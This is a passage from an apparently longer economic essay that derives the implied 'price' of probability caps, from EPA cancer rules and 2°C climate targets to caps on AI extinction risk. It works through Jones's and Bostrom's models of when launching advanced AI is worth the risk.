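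In their statistical model, the chance of a ban rose with the number of cases avoided and fell with the cost. The ratio of the two effects is the implied price, the extra cost that would exactly offset one more avoided case. One decision would only bound the price, but a large set of bans and approvals is enough to estimate it.

The implied price was about $50 million per cancer case avoided for both asbestos and pesticides in 1989 dollars, or roughly $130 million at 2025 prices. That is about nine times the US Department of Transportation's current VSL. For carcinogenic air pollutants, the price was about $15 million before 1987. A court then ruled that the agency had to decide what level of air pollution was safe without considering cost, and could consider cost only when deciding how much further to go. For the first decision, the agency settled on a usual limit of about a one in 10,000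 lifetime cancer risk for the most exposed person. This limit is close to a probability cap, although it applies to one person's risk.

Under the Superfund programme for hazardous waste, the agency generally requires a cleanup when a person's lifetime cancer risk from a site exceeds one in 10,000, regardless of how many people are at risk. The implied price of preventing a cancer case therefore varies with the number of people nearby. Suppose a cleanup costs $20 million and removes a risk of two in 10,000. It prevents 0.1 cancer cases at $200 million per case if 500 people live near the site, but ten cases at $2 million per case if 50,000 do. Researchers have found costs per case at actual sites close to the higher figure.

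James Hamilton and Kip Viscusi examined 150 Superfund sites. In *How Costly Is "Clean"?* (1999), they estimated that most cleanups would prevent fewer than 0.1 cancer cases and cost more than $100 million per case. Their companion paper, *Are Risk Regulators Rational?* (1999), found that the most effective 5 per cent of the spending achieved over 99 per cent of the reduction in cancer cases. It also found that political pressure affected the decisions, and that cleanups were stricter where residents were more likely to vote. A price inferred from these decisions partly reflects residents' political influence, so it would be a mistake to read it as the agency's considered view of what a life is worth.

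Tengs and Graham (1996), in *The Opportunity Costs of Haphazard Social Investments in Life-Saving*, estimated how many deaths result from these price differences. They collected the costs and effects of 185 life-saving measures, including medical treatments, road safety and controls on toxic chemicals. The United States was spending about $21.4 billion a year on these measures and saving about 56,700 lives. They calculated that the same money could have saved about 60,200 more lives a year if it had gone to the measures with the lowest cost per life. Equal caps lead to the same kind of loss when they imply different prices per life.

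The estimate drew strong criticism. Heinzerling and Ackerman (2002), in *The Humbugs of the Anti-Regulatory Movement*, pointed out that many of the environmental measures in the data had never been adopted, so cancelling them would free no money. The measures also have no shared budget, so if the government drops a rule on factory emissions, the factory keeps the money instead of it going to vaccines. The figure of 60,200 lives is better understood as a measure of how uneven the prices were than as a death toll from regulation.

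The implied prices could be too high or too low. They mostly leave out the benefits of preventing other illnesses and damage to nature, which makes each avoided cancer case look too expensive. But the agency's risk estimates were deliberately cautious, which makes each avoided case look too cheap.

At least one court has acted on an implied price of this kind. In 1991 a federal appeals court struck down most of the EPA's asbestos ban, partly because the agency had not shown that less strict rules would be inadequate. The judges also objected that the agency was prepared to spend tens of millions of dollars per life saved.

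### A price for passing 2°C

Climate economists have deliberately derived prices from probability limits. In many studies, they look for the cheapest policy that keeps warming below 2°C with a probability of at least two thirds, which caps the probability of exceeding 2°C at one third. Schmidt, Lorenz, Held and Kriegler (2011), in *Climate Targets Under Uncertainty*, showed that this kind of target leads to strange policy recommendations once governments expect to learn more about the climate.

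Suppose, for example, that the climate's response to emissions is equally likely to be mild, middling or severe. Doing nothing keeps warming below 2°C only if the response is mild. A moderate policy costs $10 trillion and also works if the response is middling, while an aggressive policy costs $60 trillion and works in all three cases. The moderate policy has a one-in-three chance of failing, which is the most the target allows, so the government spends $10 trillion.

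Now suppose scientists will discover the true response before the government acts. If the same cap applies to the updated probabilities, the government spends nothing in the mild case, $10 trillion in the middle case and $60 trillion in the severe case, or about $23 trillion on average. Someone who judged policies only by their cost and whether they met the target would pay to suppress the discovery. And if no policy could stay below 2°C in the severe case, the target would be impossible to meet and couldn't help the government choose a policy.

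Cost-risk analysis, which Schmidt and colleagues propose, keeps the target but uses it only to find a price. The analyst first assumes that nobody will learn anything new, and finds the charge on exceeding 2°C at which the policy that just meets the target has the best expected value. The charge then stays fixed while the policy responds to new information.

In the example, any charge between $30 trillion and $150 trillion leads the government to choose the moderate policy. At $45 trillion, that policy costs $10 trillion plus a one in three chance of the charge, for an expected total of $25 trillion. The scientists' discovery lowers the expected total to about $18 trillion, so the information is now worth having. But in the severe case the government would do nothing and accept the $45 trillion charge, because the aggressive policy costs more.

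Neubersch, Held and Otto (2014), in *Operationalizing Climate Targets Under Learning*, use a charge that grows with how far, and for how long, the temperature exceeds 2°C, so a government that has already missed the target still has a reason to cut emissions. They set the level of the charge so that, without learning, the best policy has a two in three chance of staying below 2°C.

The authors preferred this to the bare target because free information is never harmful under the expected-value rule, and the rule always gives an answer. They also preferred it to an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which needs a dollar estimate of climate damage that many researchers don't trust. The drawback is that the price, like any implied price, depends on the options available when the analyst set it. It also depends on what people knew about the climate at the time.

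### From outages to extinction

A vague unit changed the implied electricity price about eightfold, and the implied price of extinction could vary much more if a cap on AI risk doesn't say whether it covers a year or a single release. Carden and colleagues' objection also applies to AI. Work that makes an AI system less likely to cause extinction probably prevents smaller accidents too, so an analyst who attributes the whole forgone benefit to preventing extinction will overstate the price, much as the simple calculation did for reserve capacity. The Superfund problem is less relevant because everyone is exposed to extinction, so the number of people at risk doesn't vary from project to project.

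Implied prices for power cuts and cancer cases can be checked against independent evidence, which is the main thing missing for extinction. Texans have lived through power cuts and could tell a surveyor what another would cost them, and the VSL is estimated from many choices about individual risks, so an analyst can call $333,000 per megawatt-hour or $50 million per cancer case too high. Nobody has experienced extinction, and the VSL doesn't cover later generations.

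Outages also recur, which makes their probabilities easier to estimate. Carden and colleagues simulated 112,000 years for each reserve margin. Most regions had too few recent shortages to test such a model, so the researchers checked theirs against the prices paid when power was scarce but had not run short. Even with that much data, the largest outages are difficult to handle. *High-Impact, Low-Probability* (2019), a report for Australia's energy rule-maker, found no precise definition of such an event in the national market.

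Cost-risk analysis is the easiest of these methods to apply to AI, because it needs no independent value for the catastrophe. A regulator could set a cap of one in a million, calculate the price it implies, and use that price in later decisions, once there is better evidence about the risk. But the price could not show that the cap was right, because the regulator would have calculated the price from the cap.

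## Very large economic benefits

The price a cap puts on extinction rises in proportion to the benefit the cap blocks. If AI could make people infinitely rich, the price in money would therefore be infinite, even under a cap as lenient as 50 per cent.

This calculation treats every extra dollar as equally valuable. But an extra $10,000 a year would transform the life of someone who lives on $5,000, while a millionaire might not notice it. If the value of extra consumption falls fast enough as people get richer, even infinite wealth is worth only a finite amount to them, and the price of extinction is finite too.

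The economist Charles Jones assumed in his estimate of safety spending that companies would develop AI anyway. His earlier working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, set out two models of how much extinction risk would be worth taking for faster growth (Jones, 2023). *American Economic Review: Insights* published it the following year as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024).

### How fast consumption loses value

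Jones measures how good a year of life is with the utility function

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ),

or ū + log c when γ equals 1. Here c is a person's yearly consumption as a multiple of today's US average. The parameter γ (gamma), which economists call the coefficient of relative risk aversion, sets how fast extra consumption loses value. When consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar falls to a half if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2 and an eighth if γ is 3. Being dead has a utility of zero, and the constant ū sets how much better than that it is to be alive.

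To find ū, Jones starts from a VSL of about $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live. That makes a year of life worth about $250,000, or roughly six times average US consumption of $40,000. So today's utility is 6, measured in years of current consumption, which gives ū = 7 for γ = 2 and ū = 6.5 for γ = 3.

When γ is above 1, the consumption term is negative and rises towards zero as people get richer, so utility is bounded and never exceeds ū. With γ = 2, infinite consumption would raise the utility of a year of life from 6 to 7, an improvement of one sixth. With γ = 3, the improvement would be one twelfth. With γ = 1.01, the value Jones uses to approximate the logarithmic case, utility could rise from 6 to 106. When γ is 1 or below, utility has no upper limit.

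### Running the AI for a while

In Jones's simpler model, people choose how long to run an advanced AI. Each year it runs raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction. Jones says he made up the risk figure. For simplicity, all the growth and risk arrive at once, and survivors keep the higher consumption forever.

Continuing to use AI is worthwhile until a year of life is worth g/δ years of consumption, where g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk of catastrophe. Here that ratio is 10. A year of life is worth only 6 years of consumption at the start, but its value rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money.

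| γ | Years of running | Final consumption, as a multiple of today's | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33 per cent |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4 per cent |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2 per cent |

If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the ratio drops to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so nobody should switch the AI on, whatever the value of γ. The logarithmic result is therefore very fragile, because doubling a made-up number changes the advice from accepting a one in three chance of extinction to not using the AI at all.

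Even a strict cap implies only a modest price in this setting. At a risk of 1 per cent a year, a cap of one in a million allows the AI to run for about 53 minutes, which would raise consumption by 0.001 per cent, or 40 cents a year for the average American. For every future year at stake, the first moments of running bring a gain worth ten years of consumption per unit of risk, against the six that Jones counts as lost. To justify the cap, the loss from extinction would have to be only 10/6, or about 1.7, times what he assumes. No cap can imply a higher price in this model because benefit and risk shrink in proportion near zero, which is also why the levelling frontier had a maximum price.

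### Adopting it or not

The benefit can't shrink with the risk if people must either adopt the AI for good or do without it. That is the choice in Jones's richer model, where all the danger comes at the moment of adoption. Let U be total welfare, the discounted sum of everyone's utility over time. Adoption is worthwhile if its risk is below the break-even probability

δ* = 1 − U(no AI)/U(AI).

Jones assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. He discounts future utility at 1 per cent a year, after allowing for births. In his model, AI either raises growth to 10 per cent a year or brings a "singularity", meaning immediate infinite consumption. In some versions it also halves mortality, which raises the average lifespan from 100 years to 200.

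| Break-even probability in Jones's model | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent growth | 35.0% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10 per cent growth, mortality halved | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption, mortality halved | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

The figures for infinite consumption with mortality unchanged come from a short formula. With Jones's numbers,

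δ* = 1/(1 + 6(γ − 1)) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1)g₀/r),

where g₀ is growth without AI and r is the discount rate plus the death rate, both 2 per cent here. For γ = 2 this is 1/7 × 1/2, or one in 14. The 1/7 reflects how close people already are to the upper limit of utility. The 1/2 is there because ordinary growth would take them closer to it anyway, so much of what AI does is to bring the gains forward. If the economy would otherwise stagnate, the break-even probability would double to about 14 per cent.

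In the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research article *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones says 10 per cent growth would be "just as good as a singularity". In his model that is roughly true if utility is tightly bounded. Growth of 10 per cent delivers nearly three quarters of the welfare gain from infinite consumption with γ = 3, about two thirds with γ = 2, but only about 4 per cent with γ = 1.01.

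If γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of the economic literature uses values above 1 for similar reasons. That is a fair reason to distrust the logarithmic case, but it is a judgement about the conclusion, not a measurement of γ. His table has no values of γ between 1.01 and 2. With γ = 1.5, the same formulas give a break-even probability of about 10 per cent for fast growth and 17 per cent for infinite consumption.

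### The price in units of welfare

Jones asks what risk people should accept. His model can also be run in reverse, to find how bad extinction must be for a given cap to be right. Take humanity's total welfare without AI as one unit, so that welfare with AI is 1/(1 − δ*). Now suppose extinction carries an extra loss X, on top of the welfare that the model already counts as lost. Adopting an AI whose risk is exactly c gives an expected welfare of

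(1 − c)/(1 − δ*) − cX,

and refusing it gives 1. The two are equal when

X = (δ* − c)/(c(1 − δ*)).

If the cap equals δ*, X is zero and the cap matches Jones's expected-value rule. If the cap is above δ*, X is negative, which means the cap is too lenient even if extinction causes no loss beyond what Jones counts. If consumption is infinite and mortality is unchanged, the extra loss is as follows.

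| Cap | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1,400 | 6.6 | 1.6 |
| One in 10,000 | 142,000 | 770 | 260 |
| One in a million | 14 million | 77,000 | 26,000 |
| One in 100 million | 1.4 billion | 7.7 million | 2.6 million |

If γ is 3, a 1 per cent cap is easy to defend. Even with infinite wealth on offer, a person would choose that cap if they thought the loss of humanity was 2.6 times as bad as Jones's welfare sum implies. Jones notes that many people consider a 10 per cent chance of extinction worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, although the two are equally bad in his model. But to defend a cap of one in a million in the same way, a person would have to believe that the model leaves out more than 99.99 per cent of what extinction would destroy.

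Bounded utility limits X because it limits welfare with AI. Once everyone is at the upper limit of utility, more wealth adds no welfare and δ* stops rising. For strict caps and γ = 3, X is then close to 1/38 divided by the cap. Under a cap of one in a million, going from 10 per cent growth to infinite consumption raises X only from 19,000 to 26,000. With infinite consumption, tightening the cap from 1 per cent to one in a million raises X from 1.6 to 26,000. So if utility is bounded, an extreme price results mostly from a strict cap rather than from the size of AI's promised benefits.

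If each dollar is valued at what an extra dollar is worth today, infinite consumption is worth 8.3 years of current consumption when γ is 3. At US consumption levels, that is about $333,000 a person, compared with roughly $1 million if γ is 2 and $200 million if γ is 1.01. For γ = 3, a cap of one in a million then implies a price of extinction of about $333 billion a person. This is less than three times the $122 billion a person implied by the hypothetical $1 quadrillion project under the same cap, but still about 33,000 times a VSL of $10 million.

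### Longer lives and lower discounting

Halving mortality raises the break-even probability from 2.6 to 26.9 per cent when γ is 3. Jones explains that lower mortality is "in the same units" as extinction risk. Utility flattens out as consumption rises, but an extra year of life adds a whole year's utility however rich people are.

With a 1 per cent discount rate and 1 per cent mortality, a steady stream of utility is worth 50 times its annual value (1 divided by 0.02). If mortality falls to 0.5 per cent, it is worth about 67 times its annual value. People should therefore accept a risk of up to 25 per cent for the longer lives, even if they get nothing from the extra consumption. With a 3 per cent discount rate, the same fall in mortality would justify a risk of at most 12.5 per cent.

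The implied price also rises if AI halves mortality. With infinite consumption and γ = 3, halving mortality raises the extra loss X from 1.6 to about 35 under a 1 per cent cap, and from 26,000 to about 370,000 under a one-in-a-million cap.

Some of the gain comes from a larger population. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. In another of his examples, a fixed number of people are born each year instead, and nobody discounts the future. Doubling their lifespan doubles the number of people alive at any time, so a planner who adds up everyone's welfare should accept a risk of up to 50 per cent to achieve this.

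Jones then lowers his discount rate from 1 per cent to −0.45 per cent, so the planner gives much more weight to the future. The rate can be negative because he has already subtracted the birth rate.

| Break-even probability in Jones's model, infinite consumption | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, mortality unchanged | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Less discounting, mortality unchanged | 91.0% | 3.1% | 0.9% |
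| Baseline, mortality halved | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |
| Less discounting, mortality halved | 99.2% | 91.2% | 91.0% |

If mortality stays the same, caring more about the future makes people more cautious, because extinction destroys more while the gains from wealth are still limited. As the discount rate and death rate together approach zero, so does the break-even probability. A one-in-a-million cap can therefore be right with no extra loss, and its extreme shadow price can be read as a claim about how much the far future counts. For γ = 3 and infinite consumption, the break-even probability is one in a million when the two rates add up to about 0.00005 per cent a year, which makes a steady stream of utility worth about two million times its annual value. For the 1 per cent cap, the combined rate need only fall to about 0.6 per cent.

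If AI halves mortality, the same change in discounting has the opposite effect. The combined rate is 0.55 per cent without AI and 0.05 per cent with it, so a steady stream of utility is worth 11 times as much if people adopt the AI and survive. A risk of 90 per cent then looks acceptable. This result depends heavily on lower mortality continuing to enlarge the population for thousands of years, and it is hard to believe that cutting the death rate by half a percentage point would do that without any change in births.

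### A much lower estimate

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) uses almost the same utility function but reaches far more cautious results. It compares 1.75 per cent growth without AI to growth of 5 to 40 per cent with it. If the discount rate is 3 per cent and AI raises growth to 30 per cent, the break-even probability is 45 per cent for γ = 1, 0.28 per cent for γ = 1.5 and about one in 87,000 for γ = 2. Growiec and Prettner regard 1.5 as realistic. One passage in the paper gives 0.0028 per cent for that case, but the paper's table and discussion support 0.28 per cent.

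The difference from Jones comes from the value of a life. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at bare subsistence and measure consumption as a multiple of it. Their tables imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times subsistence. If average consumption is $40,000, a person could subsist on 85 cents a year. With subsistence set this low, people today are already extremely close to the upper limit of utility when γ is above 1, so further growth can add almost nothing.

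One can rerun their case using Jones's assumption that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, while keeping their growth and discount rates.

| γ | Growiec and Prettner's break-even probability | Years of consumption that a year of life is worth in their tables | Break-even probability if a year of life is worth six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
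| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 8% |

At γ = 1.5, a year of life in their calibration is worth about $17 million at US consumption levels, nearly 70 times the figure Jones takes from the VSL. Their very low numbers are therefore weak evidence that ordinary preferences support a strict cap. A cap's price can also look mild or extreme depending on what it is compared with. With γ = 2, a cap of one in a million implies an extra loss of only about 10 times humanity's welfare in their calibration, but about 85,000 times if a year of life is worth six years of consumption. The price in money is about 18 million years of current consumption per person in both cases, and the multiples differ only because lives are valued differently.

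Unlike Jones, Growiec and Prettner allow for the possibility that extinction comes long after adoption. With γ = 1.5, their planner would accept AI that was certain to kill everyone, provided this happened at least 196 years after adoption. With γ = 1, the minimum delay is 42 years. If the yearly risk instead rises with consumption without limit, a planner with γ of 1.5 or more would practically never adopt the AI.

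They also write that a more patient population would accept a higher risk of immediate extinction. Their table supports this for γ = 1 but not for γ = 1.5, where cutting the discount rate from 3 to 0.2 per cent lowers the acceptable risk from 0.28 to 0.08 per cent. That agrees with Jones's result for unchanged mortality.

Growiec and Prettner warn that nobody knows whether γ is the right parameter for this decision. Economists often estimate it from how people spread their spending over time or choose between ordinary gambles. A person's willingness to save for retirement may have little to do with how humanity should treat the risk of extinction. The same warning applies to Jones's analysis.

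### Limits on the value of population

Jones lets AI change the death rate but not the birth rate. The blogger harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, considers this arbitrary, because an AI that can make people infinitely rich and double their lifespans could presumably also affect how many children they have. The post replaces the birth and death rates with a single population growth rate, which AI raises from 1 to 2 per cent a year. This increases the acceptable risk from 30 per cent in Jones's version to 52 per cent.

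In this version, the acceptable risk rises linearly with population growth, so fast enough growth would justify near-certain extinction, which harsimony recognises as a problem. A society that made several such decisions would almost surely destroy itself. To prevent this, the post values each additional person less as the population grows, much as it does with extra consumption. Using the logarithm of the population lowers the acceptable risk to 36 per cent, and a utility function in which that value declines faster lowers it to 8 per cent.

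The 36 per cent figure rests on a mistake. To simplify the algebra, harsimony sets today's population to 1, assuming that adding a constant to a utility function makes no difference. The constant matters here because extinction has a fixed value of zero. The logarithm of 1 is also zero, so the model initially gives today's population the same value as extinction. With the real population of 8.2 billion and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the faster population growth alone would justify a risk of only about 1.4 per cent. The 8 per cent figure is more reliable, because harsimony found that with today's population the acceptable risk stays at that level whatever the growth rate.

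### One γ for rich and poor

Jones fits his utility function to the average American, but a cap on extinction risk would apply to everyone. He says in SIEPR's article that poorer countries may be more willing to gamble on AI, because an extra thousand dollars matters more to people who have little. His model implies this too. Applying his formula for infinite consumption at different starting incomes, with everything else unchanged, gives these break-even probabilities.

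| Yearly consumption | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| $12,000 | 24% | 28% |
| $40,000 | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| $80,000 | 3.6% | 0.6% |

The direction is plausible, but the size is not. With γ = 3, a year of life at an income of $12,000 is worth only about $1,000, and below about $11,100 its value is negative. With γ = 2, the value turns negative below about $5,700. Below these thresholds, the model counts a person's death as an improvement. Dollar incomes exaggerate the problem somewhat because prices are lower in poor countries, but a great many people live on less than either figure and plainly want to stay alive. Jones's American calibration therefore fails for poor people when it is applied to the whole world.

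Scaling the VSL in proportion to income, the usual shortcut for poorer countries, causes problems at very high incomes. This scaling, which gave the rough figure of $1.4 million for the average person in the world, implies that a year of life is worth six years of consumption at every income. The only utility function of this kind that fits has a γ of 5/6. Because γ is below 1, utility has no upper limit, and infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction.

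So the objection succeeds against using any single γ of 2 or more to describe everyone, but it has less effect on the implied price. Suppose nine people live on $12,000 for every one who lives on $40,000, and AI gives all of them infinite consumption. Everyone reaches the same upper limit of utility, so the group's break-even probability is the average of the individual ones, which is 22 per cent for γ = 2 and 26 per cent for γ = 3. The extra loss implied by a one-in-a-million cap rises from 77,000 to about 280,000 for γ = 2, and from 26,000 to about 350,000 for γ = 3. These increases are large, but tightening the cap by a factor of 10,000 still has a far larger effect.

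A utility function could also have a low γ at low incomes and a higher one at high incomes. This would avoid the absurd results for poor people, and the price at any given cap would stay finite as long as utility eventually levelled off. It is difficult to test whether utility does level off, because the evidence on γ comes from people choosing among much smaller gains than those in these models.

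## Benefits counted in lives and the cost of delay

Comparing wealth with survival requires an exchange rate between them, and economists disagree about what it should be. No exchange rate is needed if AI's main benefit is longer life, because the benefit and the risk can then both be measured in years of life. Jones's results for halved mortality show how much this can matter, and other work assumes a far larger fall in mortality.

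### Forty years or 1,400

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. In its simplest model, the world either launches superintelligence now or never does.

Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy as long as

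(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

so the break-even probability is about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the break-even probability would be 33 per cent. Making life twice as good as well as longer would raise these figures to 98.6 and 66.7 per cent.

The break-even probability of 97 per cent depends on counting a year of life in the distant future as much as a year now. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, which Bostrom uses in later versions of the model, 1,400 years are worth about 33 years today and 40 years about 18, so the break-even probability falls to 44 per cent.

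Bostrom labels these figures "acceptable" risk, but he doesn't recommend launching at a 97 per cent risk. He writes that the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy, and he leaves the interests of future generations for later work. Several readers rejected the person-affecting view in comments on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and he replied that he would not argue it was the correct one.

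The formula for the price in dollars also works in years. If a launch has a risk of exactly c, each person has a 1 − c chance of gaining 1,360 years. Under an expected-value rule, refusing the launch is right only if a person's death counts as a loss of at least 1,360 × (1 − c)/c years.

| Cap | Price per person if AI adds 1,360 years | Multiple of the 40 years a person would lose | Price per person if AI adds 20 years | Multiple of the 40 years a person would lose |
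|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 135,000 years | 3,400 | 1,980 years | 50 |
| 0.1 per cent | 1.36 million years | 34,000 | 20,000 years | 500 |
| One in a million | 1.36 billion years | 34 million | 20 million years | 500,000 |

Someone who holds a person-affecting view can't explain these multiples by pointing to later generations, because the view gives no weight to people whose existence depends on the choice. Even a 1 per cent cap is hard to defend on that view if it means giving up superintelligence permanently. Discounting at 3 per cent lowers the multiple, but for a 1 per cent cap and 1,400-year lives it is still about 78.

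### From never to later

A cap might only delay AI until researchers have made it safer. The forgone benefit is then only the lives AI would have saved during the delay, so the shadow price of catastrophe should be much lower than if the cap blocked AI permanently.

Suppose waiting another year costs D lives and lowers the probability of extinction by f. If extinction is as bad as losing L lives, waiting is worthwhile as long as f × L is larger than D. A government with a cap waits until the risk has fallen to the cap and then launches. Its choice matches an expected-value rule if the two sides are equal at that moment:

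L = D/f.

The implied price is the number of deaths per year of waiting divided by how fast the risk is falling per year when it reaches the cap. This is also the slope of the benefit-risk frontier when benefit is measured in lives saved by launching earlier.

Bostrom puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. Suppose that a successful launch would prevent all of them and that safety research halves the risk from AI every two years. When the risk is 1 per cent, waiting another month means about 5.2 million more deaths and lowers the risk by about 0.028 percentage points. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a shadow price of about 18 billion lives for a catastrophe.

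That is a little over twice the 8.2 billion people alive. For a 1 per cent cap, assuming that the benefits are delayed rather than lost forever reduces the multiple from 3,400 to about 2.2. On a person-affecting view, the cap is still too strict, but an error in one of the assumptions could easily account for the remaining gap.

If risk falls by a constant percentage each year, the yearly drop in percentage points shrinks in proportion to the risk. Making the cap ten times stricter therefore raises the shadow price of catastrophe tenfold. The shadow price is about 180 billion lives for a cap of 0.1 per cent and 180 trillion for a cap of one in a million.

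A shadow price measures only the last part of the wait, and the whole wait can save lives overall even when the last part doesn't. Suppose AI starts with a 10 per cent risk of extinction. Reducing the risk to 1 per cent takes 6.6 years, during which about 410 million people die, but the lower risk prevents 740 million expected deaths from AI. Reducing it from 1 per cent to one in a million takes another 27 years, during which about 1.6 billion people die, and prevents only 82 million more expected deaths.

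### The speed of safety progress

Nobody knows how quickly safety research will reduce the risk, and the price is very sensitive to it.

| Time for the risk to halve (hypothetical) | Price at a 1 per cent cap | Price at a 0.1 per cent cap | Price at a one-in-a-million cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.5 billion lives | 45 billion | 45 trillion |
| 1 year | 9 billion | 90 billion | 90 trillion |
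| 2 years | 18 billion | 180 billion | 180 trillion |
| 5 years | 45 billion | 450 billion | 450 trillion |
| 10 years | 90 billion | 900 billion | 900 trillion |

The lives of the 8.2 billion people alive today would justify a 1 per cent cap only if the risk halved at least every 11 months. For a 0.1 per cent cap, the risk would have to halve at least every 33 days, and for a one-in-a-million cap, at least every 48 minutes. Halving the risk every 11 months is conceivable during an intense research effort, but halving it every 48 minutes is not.

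Assuming that AI would prevent every death makes the shadow prices too high. If it prevented half of them, each price would be half as large. A lag between the launch and the cures matters less, because delaying the launch by a year also delays the cures by a year. If cures took ten years to reach people, the delay would still lead to a year of deaths, but ten years later.

The prices also depend on how many years of life AI would add for each person. If AI made people live for centuries, someone who died during the wait would lose about as much as someone killed by a failed launch. If it added only 20 years, someone who died during the wait would lose about 20 years and someone killed by a failed launch about 60, so the prices would be roughly a third as high.

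Waiting might also fail to reduce the risk. Bostrom warns that computing hardware and algorithms could keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. He also thinks development might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. If a delay makes the eventual launch more dangerous, it loses lives during the wait and raises the expected deaths from the launch, so no positive price on extinction justifies it.

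### Bostrom's launch dates

Bostrom works out the best launch date on similar assumptions. In his first timing model, people die at a yearly rate m₀ before the launch and m₁ after it, and the risk from AI falls at a continuous rate r. His formula for the best date is equivalent to a rule to launch as soon as the risk falls to

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

This rule works like a probability cap whose limit depends on how fast safety improves. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, he recommends waiting about eight months when it falls by 10 per cent a year, and 2.6 years when it falls by 50 per cent a year. Faster progress makes a longer wait worthwhile, but very fast progress shortens the wait again because the safety work is soon done. At 99 per cent a year, the best wait is 9.5 months.

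The model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Bostrom converts 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate of 1/40, or 2.5 per cent a year. For 8.2 billion people, that rate would mean 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the 62 million implied by his own daily figure. Most people are still fairly young, so their risk of dying this year is well below the average over the rest of their lives. Today's death rate is about 0.76 per cent, and using it in the same formula gives much stricter limits.

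| Yearly fall in AI risk | Best risk at launch if 2.5 per cent die each year | Best risk at launch if 0.76 per cent die each year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 18.6 per cent | 6.1 per cent |
| 29 per cent (halving every two years) | 6.5 per cent | 1.9 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 3.4 per cent | 1.0 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 1.0 per cent | 0.3 per cent |

The eight-month wait would become about 11 years if the death rate stayed at today's level, and somewhat less if the rate rose as people aged. At the lower rate, a 1 per cent cap is about right for existing people when the risk halves every year. No value in either column is close to one in a million.

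### A better life after the launch

It might seem that a good enough future would always justify launching at once. Bostrom shows that it would not. With discounting at rate ρ, the best risk at launch can never exceed

(m₀ + ρ)/(m₀ + ρ + r),

however good life becomes. The reason is that waiting postpones the better life but does not rule it out. If that life becomes ten times as good, each year of delay costs about ten times as much, but each percentage point of safety is also worth about ten times as much. The comparison between them hardly changes.

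For example, with Bostrom's death rate, a 3 per cent discount rate and a risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, the best risk level at which to launch is 15 per cent if life is no better afterwards, 25 per cent if it is twice as good and 32 per cent if it is ten times as good. It never exceeds 34 per cent, so launching at 50 per cent would be too early however good life became. This limits the loss from a delay, whatever the curvature of utility. A cap that delays AI gives up only a small share of AI's value each year, however large that value is.

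Discounting reduces the value of extra centuries of life, which favours waiting. But it also favours launching earlier if life would be much better after a launch, because an impatient person wants the improvement sooner. In Bostrom's model, the second effect outweighs the first when the improvement in quality is large enough.

Bostrom also allows for people who value the first extra years of life more than later ones. He notes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and immediate death. With a moderate preference of this kind, a 3 per cent discount rate and life twice as good after the launch, it is best to wait until the risk falls to about 4 per cent if it halves each year, or to 1.3 per cent if it falls by 90 per cent a year. If the risk starts below the relevant level, it is best to launch immediately.

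### Fast progress, then slow

Bostrom expects safety progress to speed up once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study the system and use it to help with their work. He expects progress to slow again as the easier problems run out. In one of his scenarios, such a system is available immediately, and the risk falls at an annual rate of 70 per cent for about four months, then 25 per cent for a year, 5 per cent for five years and 2 per cent indefinitely.

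The shadow price implied by a fixed cap changes with each stage. If the risk reaches 1 per cent during the first stage, a 1 per cent cap implies a shadow price of about 5 billion lives, which is less than the number of people alive. In the later stages it is about 22 billion, 120 billion and 310 billion. For existing people, the same cap could be too lenient in one stage and far too strict a year or two later.

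If the system starts with a 20 per cent risk, Bostrom's optimal pause is 1.3 years, which lowers the risk at launch to about 10 per cent. A 1 per cent cap would require a wait of about 110 years, and everyone who was an adult when the cap was set would almost certainly die before the launch. A temporary cap can therefore become nearly a permanent ban if safety progress slows before the risk falls to the limit.

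Bostrom advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He favours reaching the necessary capability quickly and then pausing before full deployment, because he expects each month of safety work to achieve more at that point. A cap on the risk of release is compatible with this approach, but a cap that stops development earlier could keep researchers from the systems they need to study.

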